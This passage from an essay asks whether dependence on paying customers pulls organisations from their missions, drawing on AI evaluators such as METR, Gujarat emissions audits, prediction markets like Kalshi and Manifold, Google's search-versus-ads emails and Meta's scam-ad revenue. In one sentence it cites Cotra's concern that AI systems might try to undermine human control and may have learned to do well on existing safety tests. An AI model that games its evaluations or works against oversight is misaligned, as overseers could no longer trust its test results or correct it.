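METR had already criticised Anthropic while relying on it for information. Anthropic had argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR also published two versions of the review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and recommended the first to readers.

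So dependence on access does not always lead to a favourable review. But one critical review can't show whether METR would have been harsher with guaranteed access, just as a single low grade from Moody's would not have cleared the agency of bias. METR also has a reputation to protect, and an evaluator that always approved would soon be of little use, even to the companies. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even under Gujarat's old system, but this wasn't enough to keep most auditors honest.

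Even with disclosure and bans on equity, an auditor may still feel that future work or access depends on favourable findings, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse payments that depend on the outcome. Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to the Gujarat reform, in which developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluators and set money aside to repeat their tests. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in a well-funded market for evaluation, but the Gujarat results give their plan better support than most ideas in this field have.

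Governments have their own preferences, so having a public body pay would not solve the problem. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's centre for testing AI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

The repeat visits would be the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy in AI testing. A second engineer can put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that models may have learned to do well on the existing tests. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about the same model, and a lenient evaluator could always pass off leniency as honest disagreement. Repeat tests should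 work better for narrower questions, such as whether a model will help with a specified cyberattack.

### From a measurable duty to a mission

It would be a mistake to use the 80 per cent from Gujarat, or the fifth of a category from S&P, to estimate how far revenue will push a technology company away from its mission. That mission is usually much vaguer than a rating agency's single duty to grade bonds accurately, which researchers can check by comparing its grades with a rival's or with later defaults. The payer in these studies also wanted a favourable verdict on itself, whereas an advertiser or an insurer wants a product that serves it well, which sometimes serves the public too.

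The results apply best to employees whose job is to judge their company's products, such as a safety team deciding whether a model its employer wants to sell is ready for release. Rating agencies offer a close parallel. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a single agency where two teams judged the same complex securities. One team was closer to the business side, and the other monitored ratings afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the size of the disagreement between the teams predicted later downgrades. A team's distance from the sale therefore seems to matter even when both teams have the same employer.

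How closely judgments are checked probably matters a great deal too. S&P's grades moved by a modest amount in a market where investors could look up a rival's rating of the same bond. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings on a large scale when hardly anyone checked them. The two settings differ in too many other ways to show that checking made the difference, but a mission that nobody measures seems closer to the Gujarat audits before the reform.

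An outsider could use the bond study's method on a mission that can be measured. Suppose Saltmarsh and a similar service that a coastal council pays for both give households nine hours of flood warning. Saltmarsh then signs up its insurers, and some years later it gives five hours of warning while the council's service gives eight. The council's service lost one hour, perhaps because storms became harder to predict. Saltmarsh lost four, so the insurers might account for the other three. Nobody can make this comparison for a mission like Anthropic's until somebody decides what to measure, and the company will usually want a say in that.

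## What happened to forecasting platforms that needed paying users?

Outsiders can measure how well a company forecasts by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Several companies have tried to produce forecasts for the public by running prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents, traders think the event has roughly a 40 per cent chance, and people who don't trade can see the price for free.

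In 2007, the economist Kenneth Arrow, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued in a statement that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". Arrow and many co-authors made the case again in the journal *Science* in 2008. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market, revisited the statement in Asterisk (2026), asking what had become of the idea.

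The markets can fulfill their promise only if their questions matter to someone making a decision and that person uses the answers. But traders supply the money, and a question suits them as long as it is entertaining or they think they can win.

### Manifold's search for an income

Manifold began in December 2021 as a website where anyone could create a market and bet on it with play money called mana. Users could also buy mana and turn it into charitable donations. In 2024 Manifold told its users that it "isn't working as a business". It had sold about $130,000 of mana in total and was on course to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, mostly with money from a grant. It decided to offer cash prizes.

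Most American states ban gambling and others require a licence, so Manifold borrowed a method from online casinos such as Chumba. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) explains how it works. Customers buy points, get sweepstakes tokens as a bonus, bet the tokens and exchange their winnings for money. Legally, they have only entered a prize draw. Some of Manifold's users accepted that a company has to earn money somehow, but others feared that a casino atmosphere would be bad for users and forecasts.

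Austin Chen, one of Manifold's three co-founders, left in April 2024. In *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, he wrote that for about a year the company's priorities had been to get more daily users and to reach its next round of investment. He found these goals "deeply uninspiring" and thought it especially insidious when the team's work got people addicted. He also saw more random speculation on the site and fewer of the "weird mechanism geeks" he liked. Manifold still ran on play money that year, and the pressure he felt came from the need to grow and attract investors.

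Chen also had reasons for leaving that had little to do with money. He had hoped that prediction markets would become an objective way to make decisions, but even Manifold's team did not use them to guide its decisions. He thought a yes-or-no probability left out too much of what people needed to know, and he expected AI to take over most forecasting. Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that Chen did not explicitly blame the cash prizes for his departure.

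By March 2025 Manifold had dropped the prizes. It told its investors that fewer people had used them than expected and that they made the site confusing. American regulators had also become more permissive since the plan began, which helped larger competitors. Instead, the team, now three people, planned to earn money from technology and finance firms through a job board and sponsored forecasting tournaments. Many active users worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the trading firm Jane Street, and Manifold intended to look for more like them. In 2026 Schwarz still described Manifold as a play-money site.

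Manifold gave up cash betting because it didn't sell, and principle played little part. The company never found much revenue, so its history is poor evidence that revenue corrupts forecasts. But it does show how quickly a new group of paying customers can change a company's plans. Once Manifold planned to make employers its customers, it stopped trying to reach the general public and started looking for people employers want to hire. This may have little effect on its forecasts, because users write most of the questions and no one has to show that a market on measles, for example, brings in money.

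### Why a ball game earns Kalshi more than a rare disaster

Kalshi, a New York company, runs a federally regulated exchange where people trade such contracts for real money. In its *Complaint* (2023), filed in a lawsuit against its regulator, Kalshi described its mission as helping individuals and small businesses hedge risks in ways that only large corporations could before. Hedging means buying something that pays out when an event costs you money. For example, a hotel chain might buy contracts on a hurricane to offset its losses from closed beaches. Kalshi also told the court that its prices give the public valuable forecasts.

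The company earns a fee on each trade. SGI Europe, a sports-business publication, gives the formula as 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. At even odds (P = 0.5), the fee on 100 contracts is $1.75. At a 3 per cent chance (P = 0.03), it is about 21 cents.

The gap remains when the fee is measured against the total money both sides put up. That total is always $100 for 100 contracts, because a buyer of "yes" at 3 cents, for example, is matched with a buyer of "no" at 97 cents. Kalshi's fee is 1.75 per cent of the total at even odds and 0.21 per cent at a 3 per cent chance.

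Sport offers a huge supply of questions near even odds. When one team is much stronger, an exchange can offer a contract on whether it will win by a certain margin. The Ohio Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae of Nevada, Ohio, 35 Other States* (2026) mentions a Kalshi contract on whether the Boston Celtics would beat the Miami Heat by at least eight points. Games also settle within hours, so traders can bet the same money again the next day. A trader who buys 100 contracts at even odds on one game a week pays the exchange $91 in fees over a year, compared with 21 cents if she buys 100 contracts on a disaster with a 3 per cent chance and holds them all year.

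This comparison slightly overstates the case, because people may trade a long-running contract many times before it settles. The formula is also the same for sport as for everything else, so an election contract at even odds earns the same $1.75. But there is a game to bet on nearly every day, far more often than there is an election.

Kalshi's trading shifted quickly from politics to sport once it could offer sports contracts. According to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026), politics made up 90 per cent of its volume in October and November 2024, before it had any sports contracts. From July 2024 to April 2026, sport made up 80 per cent and politics 4 per cent. In SGI Europe's weekly figures, sport's share was 39 per cent in the week of the February 2025 Super Bowl, above 90 per cent during the college basketball tournament that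 followed, and around 85 per cent or more since that September. SGI Europe also cites a Yahoo Finance estimate that sport brought in $234.6 million in fees in 2025, or 89 per cent of Kalshi's total.

Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, said in June 2026 that sport's share was falling. He relied on figures for the exchange's "Sports" category, which stood at 53 per cent in one week that month. Kalshi files more complicated sports bets, such as those that combine several games, under "Exotics". SGI Europe added the two categories together and got a share of 85.2 per cent for the same week. It had checked 100 rows of the Exotics data, and every contract in them derived from sport.

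Mansour's defence of the business itself is better. He says a bookmaker takes the other side of each bet and keeps 15 to 20 per cent, whereas Kalshi matches buyers with sellers, charges about 1 per cent and has no stake in who wins. He also says 80 per cent of Kalshi's users never trade. If so, most of them use it for free, much as the scholars of 2007 hoped. But Mansour offered the figure as a reason for sports leagues to work with Kalshi, and it doesn't show whether those users are reading about recessions or basketball.

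### What Kalshi told the courts about sport

In 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates Kalshi, blocked the company's contracts on which party would control Congress. The agency may ban an event contract that involves "gaming" if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. Kalshi sued and won in September 2024, and the agency appealed.

To show that elections aren't gaming, Kalshi (2024) told the court in its appeal brief of 15 November 2024 that sport was the classic example of gaming, and that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets". (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, and Kalshi's exchange is a derivatives market.) It added that contracts on games were unlikely to help anyone hedge, and that contests such as horse races and boxing matches carry no economic risks.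 Kalshi began offering sports contracts the following month.

Kalshi now argues that these contracts are "swaps", a type of derivative that Congress put under the CFTC in 2010, and that states therefore can't apply their gambling laws to them. But a contract on an event is a swap only if the event is associated with a possible economic consequence, which is hard to reconcile with Kalshi's earlier claim that contests carry no economic risks.

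The two positions don't flatly contradict each other. The 2024 dispute was about which contracts the agency may review, and a contract open to review can still be legal. Kalshi also pointed out in a footnote that the law had changed since 2010, because the Supreme Court struck down the main federal limit on sports betting in 2018. Still, Kalshi had used sport as its example of what Congress wanted to keep off its exchange, and within a few weeks it was selling sports contracts there.

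Most appeals courts have rejected the new argument. The Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi in a case from New Jersey, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against it, and so did the Sixth in September 2026, in a dispute with Ohio and Tennessee. *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit sided with Maryland on 17 November by two votes to one. Each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. Kalshi said the decision showed that its opponents had no coherent legal argument. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, said the judges in the majority disagreed only about which of Kalshi's arguments was worse.

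Utah has gone further than the others. In late October its prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued the state to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026) describes the dispute. The CFTC had changed its position under a chairman who took office at the end of 2025. Its 2011 rule prohibits contracts that involve gaming, but the chairman declared that sports contracts are swaps under the agency's exclusive control. The agency has since proposed rules to that effect, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog hails appeals ruling against Kalshi in Maryland sports-betting fight* (2026). ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026) reported that in December Kalshi accepted that the appeals courts disagree but asked the Supreme Court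 to wait for the new rule before taking a case.

It is hard to say whether Kalshi abandoned a mission or never had much of one. It offered no sports contracts for its first four years, but it gave nothing up by doing so, because the 2011 rule prohibited them throughout that time. Its later move into sports fits the view that Kalshi sells whatever its traders will pay for, as long as it can persuade courts that the law allows it.

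### Polymarket, with the same customers and different rules

Polymarket, Kalshi's main competitor, also depends on people who want to bet. Yet Pew Research Center found that sport made up only 39 per cent of Polymarket's volume between July 2024 and April 2026, with politics at 32 per cent and cryptocurrency at 20 per cent. These figures exclude Polymarket's new American exchange, which is much smaller.

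In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of January 2026, Alexander attributed the difference to regulation, pointing out that American regulators allow sports contracts but dislike markets on subjects such as war. Polymarket could offer those markets because it has mostly operated offshore. Kalshi's history supports his explanation, since it needed paying traders just as much in autumn 2024, when nearly all its volume was political. A platform that needs revenue can turn to sport only if it is permitted to, and American regulators and courts allowed sports contracts just as Kalshi was looking for something to sell after the election.

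Polymarket's mix of topics is more varied than Kalshi's but not much more useful. Alexander found a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would post on social media in one week. Schwarz calculates that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80 per cent of Polymarket's volume. Its American exchange, which the CFTC regulates and which traded $1.3 billion in April 2026, will be a good test of why the two platforms differ. If its topics come to resemble Kalshi's, regulation and American tastes probably explain more of the difference than anything about the two companies.

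### Schwarz's count of useful markets

Because the platforms are so large, even a small share outside sport could include a lot of useful forecasting. Schwarz tried to count it. He took every market on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026, about 194,000 in all, and removed categories he considered never useful, such as sport, entertainment and share prices. He used his company's AI tools to sort the remaining 13,500 by the kind of benefit they might bring, and was left with 6,797 that could help somebody if they were accurate and the right people saw them.

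| Possible use | Markets | Volume | Where much of the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitics |
| Planning for changes in policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A few famous questions, such as a government shutdown |
| Interpreting the news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | US interest rates (85 per cent) |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | The Epstein files (about two thirds) |

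A fifth group, markets that might produce new information, included a few dozen on AI with $25 million of volume.

Schwarz thinks the markets on risk work rather well. Nearly 200 of them cover armed conflicts and settle every day or week, and energy traders and shipping companies can use them to follow an escalating war. In June 2025 many Middle East experts dismissed the idea of an American strike on Iran's nuclear programme, but prediction markets gave it a 58 per cent chance that week, and it happened. Only stories that are already big attract enough traders to produce a reliable price, though, so these markets are better at tracking dangers than at discovering them.

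Much of the money in the other groups goes to questions that other sources already forecast. Futures markets and professional economists forecast interest rates, for example, although prediction markets update faster. Schwarz makes an exception for 196 markets on tariffs, which he thinks gave businesses accurate information they could not easily get elsewhere.

Health markets have done badly. When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it offered weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. They attracted an average of $8,000 each in trading, and no hospital system or health agency seems to have adopted the forecasts. One market put the chance that Germany would pass a certain number of cases in the last week of December 2021 at 3 per cent, and Germany passed it after the Omicron variant arrived. The low trading volume is better evidence of failure than that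 single miss, because events with a 3 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Kalshi also had little financial reason to keep offering such questions, since 100 contracts at 3 cents each would bring it 21 cents in fees under today's formula.

Traders' preferences can also spoil a question on a useful subject. Kalshi runs a weekly market on which AI model is best, and settles it with Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. A weekly ranking is ideal for people who like to bet, but a business choosing a supplier needs to know about the next year or two, and would want a better measure than users' votes.

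The count depends heavily on Schwarz's own judgement. He left out elections because he doubts that anyone would act differently on a 45 per cent chance than on a 41 per cent one, and many political donors would surely disagree. He also removed Kalshi's whole climate and weather category before he started, so his total doesn't show how much people bet on climate, though he says separately that those markets have attracted few traders. His company, FutureSearch, sells AI forecasts, and he concludes that people will soon prefer to ask an AI system. This doesn't make his figures wrong, but someone with other interests might have included different markets.

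### Does betting on sport help the useful markets?

Schwarz and other optimists about prediction markets have long argued that more bettors would make the forecasts better. The argument depends on liquidity, which is how easily someone can trade without moving the price. In a market with few traders, one careless bet can move the price a lot, and nobody can win enough to justify a week of research. Sport attracts bettors, and if some of them also bet on measles or tariffs, better-informed traders can profit by correcting their mistakes, which makes the price a more accurate forecast.

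Google's 2005 prediction market included many entertaining questions for this reason, and Schwarz did the same when he built its successor. So Kalshi didn't just invent this defence afterwards as an excuse.

To test whether trading volume improves accuracy, Schwarz looked at prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. He measured calibration, which is good if events priced at 70 cents happen about 70 per cent of the time. He also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result (one if the event happens, zero if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 35 per cent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.35 squared, or about 0.12.

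Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample, those with higher trading volume were more accurate. He found no significant relationship for shorter markets. He suggests that the busiest of these may attract badly informed traders, or that a few people placing very large bets may account for much of the volume. He also couldn't tell whether real-money markets are more accurate than play-money ones, because Kalshi and Polymarket shared too few questions with Manifold and similar sites.

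The defence's claim that sports bettors move on to useful questions has weaker support. Trading volume on useful questions grew strongly from 2023 and peaked at about $534 million a month around the election of November 2024. Kalshi introduced sport a month later. By early 2026 useful volume was about $466 million a month, and the median useful market had shrunk from $81,000 to $42,000. Pew Research Center put the two exchanges' combined volume at under $5 billion in September 2025 and about $24 billion in April 2026. Useful markets would make up roughly 2 per cent of the April total, though the two sources may count volume differently. The accuracy of useful markets improved until early 2025 and has not improved since.

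The peak exaggerates the decline somewhat, because it includes two very large markets, on Trump's inauguration and Romania's annulled election. Schwarz also concedes that sports bettors may need more time. Fees from sports markets help pay for the software and staff behind every other market, so without them the useful markets might have shrunk further or disappeared. Saltmarsh's chief executive could make the same argument about the insurers' money and the sensors. Hours of warning would settle the question for Saltmarsh, and the nearest equivalent here is the volume and accuracy of useful markets. So far, those figures don't show the improvement we would expect if the argument were right.

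### Metaculus and its donors

Metaculus asks people to forecast without betting. Like Anthropic, it is a public benefit corporation, but it gets most of its money from grants, so its questions don't have to attract traders. Over more than ten years, it has published thousands of forecasts on global risks, health and technology, including some subjects that bettors neglect.

A platform funded by donors still depends on whoever pays. If a few foundations supply most of Metaculus's income, it depends on them much as Saltmarsh would depend on one large insurer, and they can lose interest in a subject or in forecasting altogether. Funders may also support the wrong work. In 2024 Alexander quoted a pseudonymous critic who complained that funders kept paying for new tournaments to find better forecasters, although researchers had known how to do that since at least 2012. The critic asked how much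 Metaculus earned from clients and whether its forecasts had helped anyone make an important decision.

The complaint is plausible, though one angry comment is weak evidence for it. A forecasting site can show a donor its accuracy scores every year. It is much harder to show that a forecast changed a minister's decision, so a site that wants its grant renewed has reason to work on its scores.

Schwarz, Metaculus's former chief technology officer, says its forecasts were well calibrated but had minimal impact on institutions. Some individuals have used them, including Schwarz, who learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. Metaculus has also tried conditional questions about what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. Those should be the most useful to officials, but they have not caught on either.

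Governments and companies don't seem to pay more attention to a forecasting site that takes no bets, so betting revenue probably isn't the main reason they ignore Kalshi's forecasts. Whoever pays for a platform clearly influences which questions it asks, but that explains much less about why so few people act on the answers. Alexander, who once expected prediction markets to revolutionise society, wondered in Astral Codex Ten whether officials would change many plans over the difference between a 20 and a 40 per cent chance. He also listed questions he thought mattered, such as whether a housing policy would lower rents, and noted that many are slow or difficult to settle. Such questions are a poor fit for a platform that earns its money from quick bets, and they would still be difficult for one funded by grants.

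Organisations that pay for forecasts directly at least have a reason to read them. According to a yearly review of the field that Astral Codex Ten discussed in 2024, forecasting sites other than Cultivate Labs use up investors' money or donations, or turn into casinos. Cultivate Labs sells organisations the software to run their own prediction markets. Its customers are also the people it is supposed to benefit, so it has less reason to choose between the two groups.

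But a client can also want a particular answer. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by people with strong track records, asked its forecasters how COVID-19 had begun. They put the chance of a natural origin at 73 per cent. Then the client sent questions and asked for their reactions to several studies and articles, and the estimate fell to 67 per cent before ending at 74. Alexander thought the forecasters might have learned something from the new material, but he also saw that clients could bias the result this way. Good Judgment published little of the forecasters' reasoning, so readers could not tell which had happened.

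## What happened when search and social media companies sold advertising?

Cultivate Labs earns its money from the organisations that use its forecasts. Search engines and social networks earn most of theirs from advertisers, who now also pay to appear in ChatGPT. Users still have some power over these companies, because no advertiser will pay to appear on a website that nobody visits. But users can only exercise that power by leaving, which is hard if there is no good rival or if all their friends are on the same network.

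Users and advertisers often want the same thing. Someone looking for a plumber may be glad to see a plumber's advertisement. The two groups are more likely to disagree about how long the user should stay. If an improvement reduces the average number of searches people need to find what they want from 1.3 to 1.2, the search engine loses about 8 per cent of the pages on which it could show advertisements. If people like the improvement, they may come back often enough to make up for the loss, but that could take years, and the loss appears in this quarter's accounts.

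### What Google's founders promised

Google's founders described this conflict before they had a company. In 1998, while at Stanford University, Brin and Page presented their prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also pointed out that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people need. They wanted at least one good search engine to stay in academia.

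Google became a company that same year and began selling advertisements in 2000. It labelled the ads and refused payment for placement in its ordinary results, which prevented the most obvious kind of bias. When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, its *Founders' IPO Letter* told investors that Google was "not a conventional company" and that the usual structure of public ownership might jeopardise its independence. The founders also said they would give up some short-term gains to do good things for the world.

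Google kept its search engineers apart from the people responsible for advertising revenue. Bloomberg called this separation a "firewall", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*.

### The advertising team asks for more searches

The firewall came under pressure in early 2019, when Google feared it would miss its revenue target for search. The US Justice Department later sued Google for monopolising search, and the trial made public a long email exchange from February 2019 between the search managers Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2023).

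Google's finance staff asked for a few million more daily users on desktop computers in the United States and Germany. Shashi Thakur replied that nothing in the product let him produce a precise number of users. He told his colleagues, "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

Nick Fox explained the advertising team's complaint by comparing Google to a factory, where revenue is price times quantity. The advertising team worked systematically to raise the price of each search and felt that the search team did too little to increase the number of searches. Fox nevertheless thought the search team's approach was right. He wrote that the advertising team's methods had produced strong revenue growth but also two and a half screens of advertisements on mobile phones.

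The managers also discussed a company goal of increasing commercial searches (those by people looking to buy something) by 2 per cent that year. Thakur warned that helping people finish a task faster might reduce searches in the short term, though he expected it to help later. A colleague had the growth figure removed from the company's stated goals because a leak might raise investors' expectations. Fox still wanted the teams to agree on what they were doing.

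Ben Gomes, who led search at Google, concluded that his team was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help find out why searches were falling but not why revenue was falling, and he worried that "growth is all we are thinking about". He added that he could be persuaded either way. That month Google declared a "Code Yellow", an internal emergency, and engineers from search and the Chrome browser spent seven weeks looking for the reason searches had slowed.

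By May the advertising team was short of searches again. In emails released as Dischler (2023), Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, asked Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, to reconsider whether to undo a seven-month-old change to the browser's address bar that had reduced searches. Sabharwal had already written that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users. Some people who got the old version back in a test had reported it as a bug. Dischler asked, "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" But he said he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and did not want staff to hear that they were doing this because the advertising team needed revenue.

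The released emails end before the managers decide. Sabharwal had already conceded that, in hindsight, Chrome would probably have held the change back until it had others to offset the lost searches. Under such a rule, a feature that saves users time has to wait for one that makes them search more. Over several years, the rule would affect which improvements people get, even if nobody made the product worse on purpose.

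Google argued at the trial that it had won about 90 per cent of the market with a better product, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). A spokesperson told Search Engine Land (*Google Ads, Search and Chrome bosses discussed to boost ad revenue*) that an auction sets ad prices and that the company constantly improves its ads for advertisers and users. Neither answer deals with the address bar. In Google's favour, the Justice Department picked these emails because they helped its case, and they show managers openly objecting to pressure, as a firewall is meant to let them do.

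The firewall did not last in that form. In 2020 Google moved Gomes to its education products and put Prabhakar Raghavan, who had been running advertising, in charge of search as well. The emails do not show that the quarrel contributed to the change. But search lost Gomes as its guardian, and one executive became responsible for both the price and the quantity in Fox's factory analogy.

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He cited a 2020 internal study in which Google found that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. If that is right, the threat of leaving did little to protect users, who depended mostly on the standards of people like Gomes and Sabharwal.

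### Facebook's search for meaningful interactions

Facebook also made its users a public promise that its staff then had to turn into a metric. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family over videos and news that people watched passively. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, so he appeared to be giving up revenue for the company's mission of bringing people together.

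Documents that former employee Frances Haugen copied made the motive look more mixed. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that staff had also been worried because users were posting and commenting less. The new system predicted how people would respond to a post and gave it points: one for a like, five for a reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. A post likely to get 100 likes would score 100, while one likely to get 20 likes and start an argument with ten substantial comments would score 320, so more people would see the argument.

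Facebook's researchers noticed the effects fairly soon. They found that misinformation, abuse and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had begun posting more attacks because attacks now travelled further. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative.

The researchers proposed to stop rewarding posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. But according to a manager's notes from April 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. By then, Facebook was protecting this measure for its own sake, much as Merton's officials came to follow a rule for its own sake, even though the researchers had complained that it no longer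 measured meaningful interaction.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, 2020) describes another test from the same year, in which Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad. Engineers trained software to predict which posts users would rate that way and moved those posts down the feed. People then saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team called the results good except for the fall in visits and tried another approach. The version Facebook adopted demoted such posts less strongly, which left more of them in the feed but did not reduce visits.

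People may want to read posts they think are bad for the world, so visits may have fallen because the demotion made the feed duller. These documents also don't show managers counting advertising dollars. They were protecting visits and comments, which also matter for reasons other than money. But Facebook had asked its users what they thought of the posts, and then used visits to decide how far to act on their answers. Facebook earns nearly all its income from advertisements shown during those visits, so this comes close to the repeated choice of revenue over mission that is probably the clearest sign of drift.

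The managers sometimes feared that a safety measure would reduce engagement when it would not. A company that refuses every measure that might reduce engagement will also refuse some that wouldn't. Facebook, for example, had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes, and its staff argued for years about reducing the weight of anger. According to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Facebook set that weight to zero in September 2020. Users then got less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they were as active as before.

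### Did the feed change anybody's politics?

Meta, known as Facebook until 2021, denies that its feed is to blame for political division. It has better evidence for this than most companies have for their defences. Before the American election of 2020, it let outside academics design experiments on tens of thousands of consenting users.

In one experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of the ranked feed. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. In another experiment, Nyhan and colleagues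 (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by roughly a third in the feeds of about 23,000 people, again with no measurable effect on their attitudes.

These results are evidence against the idea that switching off Facebook's ranking for a few months would calm American politics. They are weaker evidence about what the ranking had done since 2018, because only the participants' own feeds changed. The parties, newspapers and friends they followed still wrote for the ordinary feed. If the Polish party was right, the main harm came from what people posted to win attention, and an experiment that changed only what participants saw would miss it. Three months is also short compared with the years many participants had already spent on the site.

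Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The "ordinary" feed in the first experiment was therefore probably cleaner than usual, which could make ranking look more harmless than it normally was. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, vouched for the research but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta controlled the data and knew far more about its systems than the academics did. METR is in a similar position at Anthropic.

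Even if their results are correct, the experiments test only one kind of harm. They can't show whether a feed misled someone about a vaccine, kept a child awake or exposed a pensioner to fraud. The fall in time spent also shows why Meta would be reluctant to give up ranking, regardless of how ranking affects politics.

### A budget for removing scams

Advertisements can also harm users. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraud, in the first article collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta had estimated in late 2024 that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It thought it was showing users 15 billion advertisements a day with clear signs of fraud, and earning about $7 billion a year from them.

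Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Suppose the software found 100 advertisers that each had a 90 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Meta would ban none of them, leaving about 90 swindlers in place to avoid banning about ten honest businesses. It charged suspected swindlers more, in what it called "penalty bids". The higher price was supposed to drive them away, but Meta also earned more from each one who stayed. Meta says that in tests the policy reduced scam reports and slightly reduced its own revenue. If so, the policy helped to reduce scams, although it still left many of the suspect advertisements running.

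The clearest evidence of a choice is Meta's limit on how much revenue it could lose to enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. The limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake.

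That is about 1.5 per cent of what Meta would have earned from scams and banned goods if their share of revenue was still 10 per cent. But the comparison probably makes the limit look tighter than it was. Meta sells advertising space by auction, so when it blocks a swindler, the next bidder usually takes the space and Meta loses only the difference between the two bids. Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from such advertisements to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in 2027, which would have been impossible if every dollar removed counted against the limit. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the figure given as the limit came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

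Stone also called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he would not give a better one. He said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that Meta had removed 134 million such advertisements so far in 2025. But reports are an uncertain measure, because people who expect no reply may stop reporting. Meta's own staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

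The documents also compared the profits with the likely fines. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but every six months it was earning $3.5 billion from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. According to one document, this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement, and the leadership had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy.

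Meta's sales to Chinese advertisers provide something close to a before-and-after test of enforcement. Chinese companies spent over $18 billion on Meta's advertising in 2024, and Meta calculated that 19 per cent of it came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year. According to a document from late 2024, the team was then "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen back to 16 per cent. At 2024 sales, the ten percentage points that the team removed were worth about $1.8 billion a year.

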